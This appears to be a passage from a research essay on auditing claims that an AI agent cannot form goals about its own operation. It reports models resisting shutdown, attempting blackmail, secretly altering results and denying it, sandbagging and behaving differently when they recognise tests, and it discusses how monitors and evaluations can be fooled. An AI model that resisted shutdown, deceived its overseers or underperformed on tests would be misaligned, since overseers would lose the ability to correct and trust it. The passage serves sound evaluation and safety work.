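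One sentence reduced o3's interference from 79 runs to 7, which is a useful improvement for an operator. For an auditor testing the claim that o3 cannot form a goal about its own shutdown, 7 runs undermine the claim as much as 79 would, provided that the model's representation of an outcome guided its behaviour in those runs. Even a 2% rate of such behaviour is enough to undermine the claim, and it is easy to miss. If the behaviour occurs independently in 2% of runs, a tester who stops after 50 has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of never seeing it.

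Chin reports that recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original blackmail test, but that Anthropic has since found four other kinds of misconduct in tests of agents, including tampering with code. The training behind the low scores, which included stories about well-behaved AI, changed what the models tend to do, but it gives no reason to think they have lost the ability to represent their own replacement. The stories may even have improved that ability.

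In the first Palisade trials, Claude and Gemini models almost always complied with shutdown, while o3 usually did not under the same conditions. Palisade suggests that reinforcement learning on maths and coding may be responsible, because it rewards a correct final answer and can teach a model to work around obstacles. If so, the behaviour would depend more on how a developer trains a model than on the fact that it is a language model. In December 2025 Palisade repeated the experiment with a robot, and an instruction to allow shutdown again reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

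The models resisted shutdown more when Palisade told them that they would never run again, which bears on whether they represented the shutdown as their own. A model that treated the script only as an obstacle to the next maths problem should not be affected by this, since either kind of shutdown stops the task. The result suggests that at least some models responded to the permanence of the shutdown. But the phrase is also dramatic and resembles the openings of stories about threatened machines, which could explain the increase instead.

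### Ambiguous instructions and role-play

Critics have offered two innocent explanations for these results. The first is that the models were confused. Palisade told its models to finish the problems and warned them about a script that would prevent this, but didn't say which mattered more. The fall in o3's rate supports this explanation, as does the Google DeepMind experiment that Thorstad describes, in which clearer instructions eliminated the resistance. Grok 4's behavior fits it poorly, because the model interfered in about nine out of ten runs even though its instructions ranked shutdown above everything else.

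Even if a model acts to stay on until it finishes its problems only because it is confused about its priorities, it still has a temporary goal about shutdown. Ambiguous instructions are a good reason to doubt that the model would resist a clear order, but they give little reason to doubt that it can form such a goal.

The other explanation is that the models were playing a role. Anthropic's researchers deliberately removed the less harmful options from their scenario, and they had not seen such behaviour in real use. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the writer nostalgebraist describes instructing Claude Opus 4 to play a deceptive character that was aware of its situation. The model did this very well, which nostalgebraist finds unsurprising because it was trained on discussions and research papers that describe such characters.

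If a scenario reads like the opening of a story about a rogue AI, the model's continuation may reflect the stories in its training data more than what it would do in an office. That is a serious objection to treating the experiments as forecasts. But the same scenarios are evidence against a claim that the model cannot form goals about how it is run, because a prompt that produces a convincing schemer has brought out much of the capability. nostalgebraist reports that "neither a lack of capability nor an excess of 'alignment'" kept the model from taking the role. It remains uncertain whether a model would use its tools to carry out the character's plans, though in the shutdown experiments this did happen.

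A model's actions are better evidence of its goals than its statements are. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic assessed the model's stated goals separately from its attempts at blackmail and at copying itself. In one Apollo test, o1 secretly altered its results in 19% of runs to serve the goal it had been given. When Apollo asked about this afterwards, o1 denied it or gave another explanation in 99% of cases, according to Chin.

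### Where an inability claim is still plausible

It is no longer credible to claim that a leading general-purpose model with tools cannot form goals about how it is run. Gemini 3.1 Pro changes its own output limit when a task requires it, and several older models acted against their own shutdown. Palisade judged in 2025 that the models of the time could not plan independently enough to carry out a meaningful self-preservation strategy, but that judgement was about whether they could succeed, not whether they could form the goal. The developer of a leading model with tools can still argue that it will behave well or that safeguards will contain it.

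The claim that a system cannot form goals about how it is run is most plausible for systems with a fixed and narrow set of representations, such as a chess program or a fraud detector. Neither can represent the fact that its owner plans to replace it, and users have no way to enter that fact. An auditor could confirm this largely by examining the system's inputs and outputs, without having to interpret a failed test. The exception is a narrow system that receives data about its own condition, such as a vehicle with a battery monitor.

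Google's challenges and the shutdown experiments concentrated on leading models, so their results provide little evidence about what a much smaller language model can do. A small model would probably fail Max Tokens, but it might fail because it loses track of any task with several steps. That would be a real limit, but a better scaffold could remove it by keeping track of the steps for the model. The failure would be much better evidence of the limit that the developer claims if the model completed equally long tasks on other subjects and failed only when the obstacle was one of its own operating conditions.

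The hypothetical billing agent already handles multi-step tasks, so its auditor could run that comparison. Suppose the agent has forty refunds to process, a session limit that stops it after twenty, and a tool on the developer's list that can raise the limit. In a matched version, the limit applies to a separate payment program, and the same tool can raise it. If the agent solves the matched version but repeatedly fails the original, it may be unable to connect the limit with its own work. The auditor would then tell the agent that the limit applies to it. If the agent then succeeds, the developer can defend only the narrower claim that the agent does not work out such facts for itself.

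## How failed tests can support a claim of inability

Suppose the billing agent's auditor runs the session-limit test 300 times, and the agent never connects the limit with its own work. This doesn't prove inability. The agent may make the connection so rarely that 300 trials missed it by chance, or the test may be so poor that it would have missed the capability in any system. Statistics can put an upper limit on how often the agent makes the connection in this test, but judging whether the test could detect the capability requires evidence about the test itself.

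### What 300 clean trials rule out

Call a trial a success if the agent shows the capability, and clean if it does not. If the agent succeeds in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent, the probability of no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the same formula for any error rate and credits it to a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. At a 5% error rate, the bound is close to 3/n unless n is small. For 300 clean trials, it is just under 1%. If the invented agent handles 100,000 sessions a day, and those sessions resemble the test, it could still pursue a goal about how it is run in about 1,000 of them. To reduce that to one session a day, the auditor would need about 300,000 clean trials.

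Clean results are also weaker evidence about rare behaviour than about common behaviour. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a risky model with one that misbehaves half as often. If the risky model misbehaves once in 100 prompts, 457 clean prompts cut the odds that the tester has the risky model rather than the safer one to a tenth of their starting value. If it misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts, 520 clean prompts cut those odds only to 77% of their starting value. Below a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, which the billing agent would reach by misbehaving little more than once a day, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds. Kaur concludes that at such low rates evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

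These figures assume independent trials, which test writers rarely produce. Suppose the auditor wrote 12 scenarios and reworded each one 25 times. An agent that fails one version will probably fail the next, so the later versions add little evidence. The standard correction, which Kaur applies to AI benchmarks, divides the total number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1 the divisor is 3.4, so the 300 trials provide about as much evidence as 88 independent ones. The bound rises to about 3.3%, or 3,300 sessions a day. This correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends modeling the dependence statistically for a published result. Kaur also warns that an expert who asks a hundred questions, choosing each based on the last answer, has run only one trial.

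Unrepresentative tasks do more damage, because they can leave the auditor with no bound on behaviour in real use. If the agent forms goals about its replacement only after a customer mentions the replacement, and no test mentions it, then 300 trials without such a goal put no limit on how often the agent forms one when a customer does mention it. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what hostile users type. The billing agent's auditor could avoid much of the problem by building test tasks from recorded sessions and adding news about how the agent is run to some of them.

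Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal test. The evaluator chooses a threshold in advance for how often the capability appears, and may report it as absent only if the results would be improbable at that rate or above. With a threshold of 1%, this takes 299 trials in which the capability never appears. A sequential version, in which the evaluator weighs the evidence after every trial and stops once it is sufficient, needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability really is absent.

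Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several capabilities at once. If the auditor tests the billing agent separately for goals about shutdown, replacement, retraining and workload, with a 5% risk of error each time, the risk of wrongly clearing at least one can reach almost one in five. The simplest correction divides the 5% by four, which raises the requirement from 299 to 437 clean trials for each condition. When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them. Even a large enough evaluation would show only that successes are rarer than the threshold under the test conditions, which is weaker than the developer's claim that the system "cannot" form these goals.

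### How often a capable system would fail

A mistake in the description of the tool that raises the session limit could make a fully capable agent fail all 300 trials, and more trials would not reveal the mistake. The auditor therefore has to estimate how likely an agent with the capability would be to fail all 300.

Suppose that before the test the auditor puts the probability that the capability is present at 30%, judging from similar systems. Suppose also that a system without the capability always fails. If f is the probability that a capable system fails the test as a whole, then after a failure the probability that the capability is present is

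0.3f / (0.3f + 0.7).

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% probability that a system can form goals about how it is run, and the system then fails a test that any incapable system would fail. If a capable system would fail the test 20% of the time, the probability that this system is capable drops to about 8%. If a capable system would fail 60% of the time, the probability drops to about 20%. If a capable system would always fail, the probability stays at 30%, because the failure gives the auditor no evidence of inability.

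Repeating a test helps only if the repetitions can fail for different reasons. Two independent failures on the weaker test would reduce the probability from 20% to about 13%. But if a capable system fails because of the faulty tool description, it will fail both times, and the probability stays at 20%. Improving the test is usually better. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing campaign exposes 90% of the systems that have a problem and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. One such campaign that finds nothing provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed benchmark for behaviour that occurs at a rate of one in 1,000.

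An auditor can estimate f with a positive control, a system known to have the capability. For the billing agent, the auditor could train 20 copies to manage their own session limits, each in a different way, and give them to testers who do not know which systems are which. If the testers find the capability in 16 of the 20, the estimate of f is 20%. With so few copies, the true value could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, so the probability that the capability is present after a failed test is between about 2% and 16%. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

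The copies may also be easier to expose than a system that acquired the capability by itself. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses the similar problem of showing that a test would catch a misaligned model. Testers can plant bad behaviour in similar models and see whether the test finds it, or they can check whether the actual model can fool the test. The post argues that current evidence of either kind is not strong.

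Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish what a system is able to do but never the upper limit of its abilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers brought out its best performance. This is a serious objection to an unlimited claim of inability, but it has less force against a claim with stated limits, such as the invented one. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can in principle assess misuse if they are better than the attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. Similarly, the billing agent's auditor has to do better than customers and engineers could within the stated limits, which is difficult but possible.

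### Weak elicitation

The most common reason a capable system fails a test is weak elicitation, meaning that the testers did not get its best performance. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts, so the original result had greatly understated the model's ability.

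RE-Bench is a set of research engineering tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A score of 0 matches the starting solution given to the model, and 1 matches a human expert. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reports that Anthropic obtained 0.21 from one Claude model on part of RE-Bench, while METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from the same model on the same part.

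Anthropic's side of the comparison comes from the system card for the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic ran modified versions of four RE-Bench tasks. The card's text gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 0.2386, and a chart compares it with the older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), which Stein-Perlman calls Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic describes the improvement as very mild and within the noise, and warns that its scores are "not directly comparable" with METR's because the two organisations use different infrastructure.

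Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he allows that there may be a good reason for the difference. The explanation matters because the gap of 0.30 is ten times the apparent gain from one model to the next. Without a breakdown of the two set-ups, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from elicitation, but an outsider who saw only the lower score could have seriously underestimated the model. Both models are now old. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists a success rate of 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, but that figure uses pass-or-fail scoring and cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

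Other test scores also rose sharply when the testing or scoring method changed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites research in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with more elicitation. Stein-Perlman notes that Google DeepMind raised a score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts.

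Several failed attempts are also stronger evidence of inability than one. Suppose a capable system succeeds in 10% of independent attempts. It fails a single attempt 90% of the time, so one failure would lower the auditor's probability that the system is capable only from 30% to 28%. It fails ten attempts in a row 35% of the time, so ten failures would lower that probability from 30% to 13%. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded in one of ten tries, reasoning that developers could probably improve a 10% success rate easily.

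The auditor can start checking for weak elicitation by reading the transcripts. If an agent stops early or puts its answer in the wrong format, a customer's engineer could fix the problem in an afternoon. The matched test with the payment program can then help rule out clumsy tools and lost steps as causes of the failure.

The auditor should also increase the effort until the results stop improving. METR (2024) recommends refining prompts and scaffolds on one set of tasks and measuring performance on another, so that the score reflects what the model could do after plausible improvements. But scores may keep rising for a long time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger computing budgets and repeated chances to submit an answer, and still describes its results as a conservative lower bound because more elaborate methods might have done better. METR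 suggests a safety margin for gains that come after the test, and *Safety Cases* (2024), on structured arguments that a system is safe, requires a large margin for any argument from inability. A billing agent has such a margin if it fails even when the instructions almost spell out the connection between the limit and its own work, but not if it fails only the hardest version of the test.

Training in good behaviour can also hide an ability. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, gave several models a multiple-choice test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75% on the knowledge test, but GPT-4o complied with half of the requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Someone who saw only the compliance rates might have concluded that o1 knew much less chemistry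 than GPT-4o. Bowen and colleagues recommend that companies test models both before and after adding safeguards. The billing agent's auditor would likewise need a version of the model from before the developer taught it to decline requests outside billing.

### Sandbagging

A system may also sandbag, which means performing below its ability on a test, either by its own choice or because someone trained it to. A system that sandbags consistently will fail every trial, so f is close to 100% and the auditor learns almost nothing from the failures.

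If the billing agent failed a test because it wanted to avoid being retrained, it would already have a goal about how it is run, and the developer's claim would be false. But a model can sandbag without such a goal. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer could cause sandbagging by accident, for example through a shallow attempt at unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge or skills. A developer who has tried to remove a capability therefore has a special reason to check that it is gone and not just hidden.

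To study sandbagging, researchers need models that they know have a hidden ability. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models, which are trained to do badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers can use the password to confirm that the ability is still there, and they can test methods of recovering it without the password.

Taylor and colleagues, most of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, used password-locked models in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two sandbagged, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might mislead an investigator. The other team, which had to find the sandbaggers, spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five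 correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and varying prompts | Missed a sandbagging model and made harmless ones look suspicious |
| Probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity | Gave correct signals on one sandbagging model, but harmless habits caused false alarms |
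| Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task | Restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but sometimes improved harmless ones as well |
| Fine-tuning on different tasks, or training against refusals | Did not reliably remove or reveal sandbagging |

If fine-tuning improves a model that wasn't sandbagging, a test for sandbagging can raise a false alarm. An auditor of an inability claim can worry less about this. The hypothetical claim covers fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples, so if fine-tuning on one demonstration produces the capability, the claim is false whether the model was hiding the capability or learned it quickly.

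The method is harder to apply to goals about operating conditions. A correct demonstration of a maths problem shows how to solve it, but a demonstration of an agent raising its own session limit also supplies the goal. The developer could reply that the auditor had taught the agent what to want. This would not defend the original claim, which covers fine-tuning on any content, but it could defend the narrower claim that the agent does not work out such goals for itself. To test the narrower claim, the auditor could train the agent on examples of removing obstacles from other programs' work, then see whether it removes an obstacle from its own work. However, this is training on a different task, and such training did not uncover sandbagging in the contest.

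Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of goals of their own. They tested only ten models over two games, with a single team of investigators, so an auditor cannot take a detection rate for f from their results. An auditor who has only talked to a model, without training it, has weak grounds for saying that it is not sandbagging.

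### Models that recognise tests

A model that realises it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon recognises tests more often than earlier models, which suggests that the problem is growing, but its extent is hard to measure. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied Gemini, it counted only runs in which the model clearly wrote in its reasoning that the situation was artificial. Many other runs contained faint signs of the same suspicion. A rate based on written reasoning may therefore be too low, and it will vary with how strictly the researchers count.

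Anthropic found some evidence that a Claude Opus model behaves better when it recognises a test. The model misbehaved less when it mentioned that it might be in a test, and more when researchers suppressed such thoughts. Google DeepMind found a different pattern when it tested Gemini on a number-guessing task that allows cheating, forty workplace tasks that conflict with ethical rules, and a version of the blackmail scenario. Gemini acted unethically almost as often in the runs where it clearly believed the scenario was artificial as it did overall.

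Gemini's behaviour varied with the kind of test it thought it was in. It misbehaved less when it suspected a trap or a safety evaluation, and more when it took the scenario for a puzzle or for a simulation in which it should play along. In one run it first described the task as an ethics test, then falsified the data anyway and called the situation "an incredibly clever puzzle". The team stresses that the pattern is a correlation and does not show that the model's beliefs about the test caused its behaviour.

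Behaviour in an artificial scenario could be either better or worse than behaviour in real use, which is a problem for a study of propensity. For a test of capability, the direction of the effect matters more. A model that believes it is solving a puzzle is probably trying hard, so its failure is relatively good evidence of inability. Failure is weaker evidence when the model suspects a safety evaluation, because it may be holding back. Positive controls do not remove this difficulty. Kaur points out that a detection rate measured on a reference model will be too high if the target model changes its behaviour when it suspects a test.

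The auditor can vary what the agent is likely to believe about its situation. The billing agent could face the session limit in a copy of an ordinary working day, in a task described as a puzzle, and in a task described as a safety evaluation. Similar failures in all three would make it less likely that the agent is responding to the test rather than to the limit. But if the agent raises the limit only when the instructions mention a puzzle, without having been given the goal or any hint that the limit is its own, then it has the capability, and even the narrower version of the developer's claim is false.

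## An outside review of one developer's inability argument

Besides reporting test results, the billing developer has to explain why the agent's failures support its claim. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power set out this kind of explanation in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry began formally using safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for an AI model, based on an inability argument. Outside reviewers later examined it step by step, and several of their objections would also apply to the billing agent.

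### How an inability argument is built

*Safety Cases* sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four types and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is a baby who can't walk (inability), if he is in jail (control), if he wouldn't steal it even given the chance (trustworthiness), or if a reliable security firm vouches for its safety (deference). An inability argument must show that the system would be harmless without controls, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.

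To make the argument, a developer needs a red team, people who take the attacker's side and list the ways the system or its users could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that any system capable of the harm should be able to do. The developer has to show that the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, that fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities, and that the system will keep failing for as long as it is in use. It also has to show that the red team is about as inventive as the attackers it stands in for. *Safety Cases* rates such arguments as potentially strong but expects them to fail for much more capable systems, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

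Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. Their notation consists of claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. An argument can divide a claim into smaller ones (decomposition) or replace it with a similar claim that is easier to test (substitution). Each step depends on a side-claim that may be false. The developer also records defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might not support the claim.

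For the billing agent, decomposition would divide "cannot form goals about how it is run" into claims about shutdown, replacement, retraining and workload. The side-claim that these four are enough is doubtful because they leave out monitoring, copying and memory. Substitution would replace "cannot form a goal about its workload" with "fails the session-limit test". Its side-claim is that an agent able to form the goal would pass the test, and a misleading tool description would be a defeater for that claim.

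Under the template, developers should provide separate evidence against weak elicitation and against sandbagging, and a written procedure for revising the case when circumstances change. They should also test the easiest routes to harm first, because a system that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This shortcut works only if there is a reliable order of difficulty, and there may not be one for goals about operating conditions. An agent might read about its shutdown in an email and try to prevent it, yet never work out that a session limit applies to its own work.

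The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff helped write *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, says the template makes explicit what people already assume when they cite failed capability tests as evidence of safety. The paper recommends the approach for systems with low enough capabilities, but warns that confidence should fall as test scores approach a danger threshold. The template covers only part of a full safety case, which would also include evidence about the developer's staff and safety culture.

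### Google DeepMind's argument

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer does not share. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe two branches of the argument:

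1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Like Google, the billing developer argues that several capabilities are necessary and that at least one is missing. Google supported the first claim with research literature and a comparison with human employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the second claim, Google used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, apparently the same eleven it later gave to Gemini 3 Pro.

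The reviewers noted early on that the comparison with employees makes this partly a control argument. The model needs great stealth only because someone is watching it, and it would need none on an unmonitored server. The billing developer's claim does not depend on oversight in this way, because it is about forming goals, and oversight can only stop an agent from achieving them.

### The review and its verdict

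Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Google clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the team. The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that one of the authors, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop.

Each reviewer first read Google's paper alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. The team then modelled the system, traced ways it could cause harm, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that Google had not justified its conclusion. *Safety Cases* had recommended a similar process, in which outside experts present a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case, as in a trial.

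Many of the main problems were clear on first reading. The reviewers say that with closer contact with Google, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. An auditor with limited time might benefit from reading the developer's argument closely before running any tests.

Barrett and colleagues weighed the evidence by asking whether the test results would be more likely if each claim were true than if it were false. They did not give numbers, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

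| Claim | Support in the stealth branch | Support in the awareness branch |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the capability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model did poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the capability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The evidence gives moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the behaviours Google tested, but only weak support to the claim that matters for deployment. A model could fail the awareness tests because it gives up early or uses tools badly, not because it lacks situational awareness. The ratings are rough, and the two reviewers who produced them said the exercise was valuable but its results were not directly useful.

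### The system around the model

The reviewers could not tell whether Google's claim covered only the model's weights or also its scaffold, memory and tools. They drew up their own description of a likely deployment, with eleven components, including a memory store, safety monitors and human reviewers. They concluded that Google had tested only one of them, the language model. That is a slight overstatement, because they also report that the awareness tests ran the model as an agent on a Linux computer, with access to configuration files and sometimes to its own code. But an outsider cannot tell how closely the software around the model in these tests resembled what Google's staff would use.

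This is a serious objection because a prompt or a memory store can supply facts about the deployment that the model lacks. Google's term "internal deployment" was also vague, since it could have meant Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

The billing developer's claim avoids much of this objection because it lists the weights, instructions, tools and memory it covers, but the auditor would still have to test them together.

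### Sandbagging and the narrow set of tests

Google itself named sandbagging as a possible weakness but, according to the reviewers, did nothing to rule it out. This makes the argument partly circular for the awareness tests. A model must know something about its situation to underperform deliberately, so accepting its low scores as accurate assumes part of what they are supposed to prove.

The reviewers also ask too much when they criticize the "absence of a proof" against sandbagging. The contest with password-locked models suggests that no current method could provide one. They could reasonably have expected Google to fine-tune the model on the test tasks and report the results, since *Safety Cases* makes this a standard step.

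In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the agent has to realise that it can't finish its task without changing a configuration file. The other two involve a broken tool and information in log files. The reviewers therefore count only about three distinct tests. Later results suggest that this count is too low. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven challenges it was given. If those were the same eleven tests, it solved at least one of the nine similar ones and failed at least six, so the nine cannot all be the same test in different words.

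They still cover a narrow range of subjects. For example, none covers awareness that builds up over several sessions. Similarly, the billing agent's auditor could write a hundred versions of the session-limit test and learn little about whether the agent can form goals about being replaced.

The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported Google's claim. In one, the model has to cover up its own misconduct, and in the other it has to get prohibited content past an automatic monitor. A test of whether models could secretly influence a person's decision was evidence against the claim, because the models succeeded undetected in 35% to 56% of cases. Google also had few human results for comparison, and those were noisy.

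### Harm without stealth

The reviewers challenged the first branch by looking for severe harm that had required little stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, causing losses of more than $460 million. In both cases a bad change passed ordinary checks without anyone having to hide it.

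CrowdStrike is a good counter-example to Google's supporting claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its losses were less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

Both cases also count against Google's headline claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim in the text of Google's paper, which concerns harm through scheming. Because both were accidents, they do not show how much stealth a saboteur would need, although they suggest that a saboteur might have to get only one change past the reviewers.

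Neither case shows whether a system can form a goal, because a faulty update has no goal. Refuting the billing developer's premise would take a different kind of counter-example, such as the agent told to keep "billing-7" running. Stealth is irrelevant to that premise, because an agent can form a goal about its replacement and pursue it openly. A developer who borrowed Google's argument could therefore use only the half about situational awareness.

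Barrett and colleagues further object that Google tried to show only that at least one of the two capabilities was missing. They recommend showing that both are missing. Suppose an auditor is 80% confident that each capability is missing, and the two judgements are independent. The auditor can be 96% confident that at least one is missing, but only 64% confident that both are.

Google's version is easier to establish, but it works only if severe harm requires both capabilities. If the system lacks both, the argument works as long as harm requires at least one. The billing developer could protect its argument in the same way by showing that its agent lacks two capabilities. If one turned out to be unnecessary, as self-location is when someone supplies the goal, the argument could still rely on the agent lacking the other.

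### How long the argument holds

According to an appendix to the review, Google's case covered only "immediate successors" released within four months. The reviewers object that this limit was informal and that Google named no measurable change that would make the case expire sooner. Google also had commercial reasons to build the capabilities it argued were missing. Situational awareness makes an agent more useful, as does understanding what other people believe, which deception also requires.

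Google's later results support this objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro's near-perfect scores on three awareness challenges came about nine months after the safety case, well outside the four-month limit, but only three months after Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro. A new four-month period starting with that report would have covered Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though it could already do some of what its predecessor could not. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that developers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system.

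### A research paper judged by deployment standards

The reviewers did not know whether Google had used the safety case to decide on a release. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, but in a later version of its safety framework, from September 2025, Google described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers applied deployment standards anyway and set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a good way to counter a developer's bias but also tends to produce a long list of faults.

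Google had already raised ten of the twenty objections in the reviewers' detailed list. The reviewers praise the case as unusually explicit and commend Google for releasing its tests. They also say the gaps reflect the state of the field and not a failing unique to Google.

The choice of standard matters most for the reviewers' objection to any reliance on behavioural tests. For systems that could cause severe harm, they cite a typical target of about one failure in a billion. Even with perfectly representative tests, an auditor would need about three billion independent trials without a failure to support that figure with 95% confidence. An exploratory paper does not have to meet this target, and a billing agent that can only look up accounts and issue refunds may not have to either. The reviewers want the required rigour to depend on how severe the harm could be, how many people are exposed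 to it, and how easily someone could stop it.

### What developers should supply

Barrett and colleagues list what a developer should give its reviewers. The right-hand column below applies their main requests to the billing agent.

| What the reviewers ask for | What the billing agent's developer would supply |
|---|---|
| The decision that the case supports | Whether to put this version of the agent into service |
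| A description of the system and its surroundings | The weights, instructions, tools, memory and scaffold, and who can use or change them |
| Full details of each test | Prompts, number of attempts, pass mark and the reason for it, and any checks for sandbagging |
| An argument that the tests apply to real use | Why failing the session-limit test is evidence about other goals |
| Known weaknesses and remaining risk | The least certain step in the argument, and why the developer accepts the risk |
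| Conditions that would end the case | The six-month limit, and any change or test result that would end it sooner |

The reviewers also want evidence about the developer's internal practices. Without strict control over changes to the model, a test result for one version is weak evidence about the next. The developer should protect its testing software, since a model with access to it could tamper with its own results. Where possible, reviewers should be able to run tests themselves. If some evidence must stay confidential, the developer should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and let trusted reviewers see it under controlled conditions.

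A company that builds its product on another firm's model also depends on that firm for part of its safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its products, and used Google's argument as a possible component of the company's safety case. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but that developers of leading models do not currently provide one. The billing agent's developer trained its own model and could write that part itself, but a competitor that bought its model from a supplier would need the supplier to provide it.

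## How fine-tuning brings back suppressed capabilities

The billing agent's developer claims that the agent's limit survives fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples of any content. Fine-tuning could make that claim false by exposing a suppressed capability, which was already in the weights, or by teaching the agent a capability it lacked. It could also give the agent a goal directly, for instance if the examples show an AI system trying to avoid replacement.

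Suppose the agent always fails the session-limit test, in which it can finish its refunds only by raising its own limit. A customer then fine-tunes it on 200 ordinary billing conversations, none of them about limits, and it passes. The training probably exposed an ability the agent already had. If the agent instead passes only after training on 8,000 worked examples of software changing its own settings, those examples may well have taught it the ability. Either result refutes the developer's full claim. But a customer can expose a suppressed capability by accident, while teaching an absent one usually takes suitable data and some intent.

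Most of the evidence comes from studies of unlearning, which researchers have mainly used to remove hazardous knowledge from finished models. The invented developer filtered its training data instead. A competitor that bought a general-purpose model could not filter the data used to train it, so it would probably have to rely on unlearning.

### Why a suppressed capability is cheap to expose

A model's weights are like the coordinates of a point in a space with billions of dimensions. If θ is the original model and θ′ the unlearned one, the distance between them is

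‖θ − θ′‖ = √Σ(θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)².

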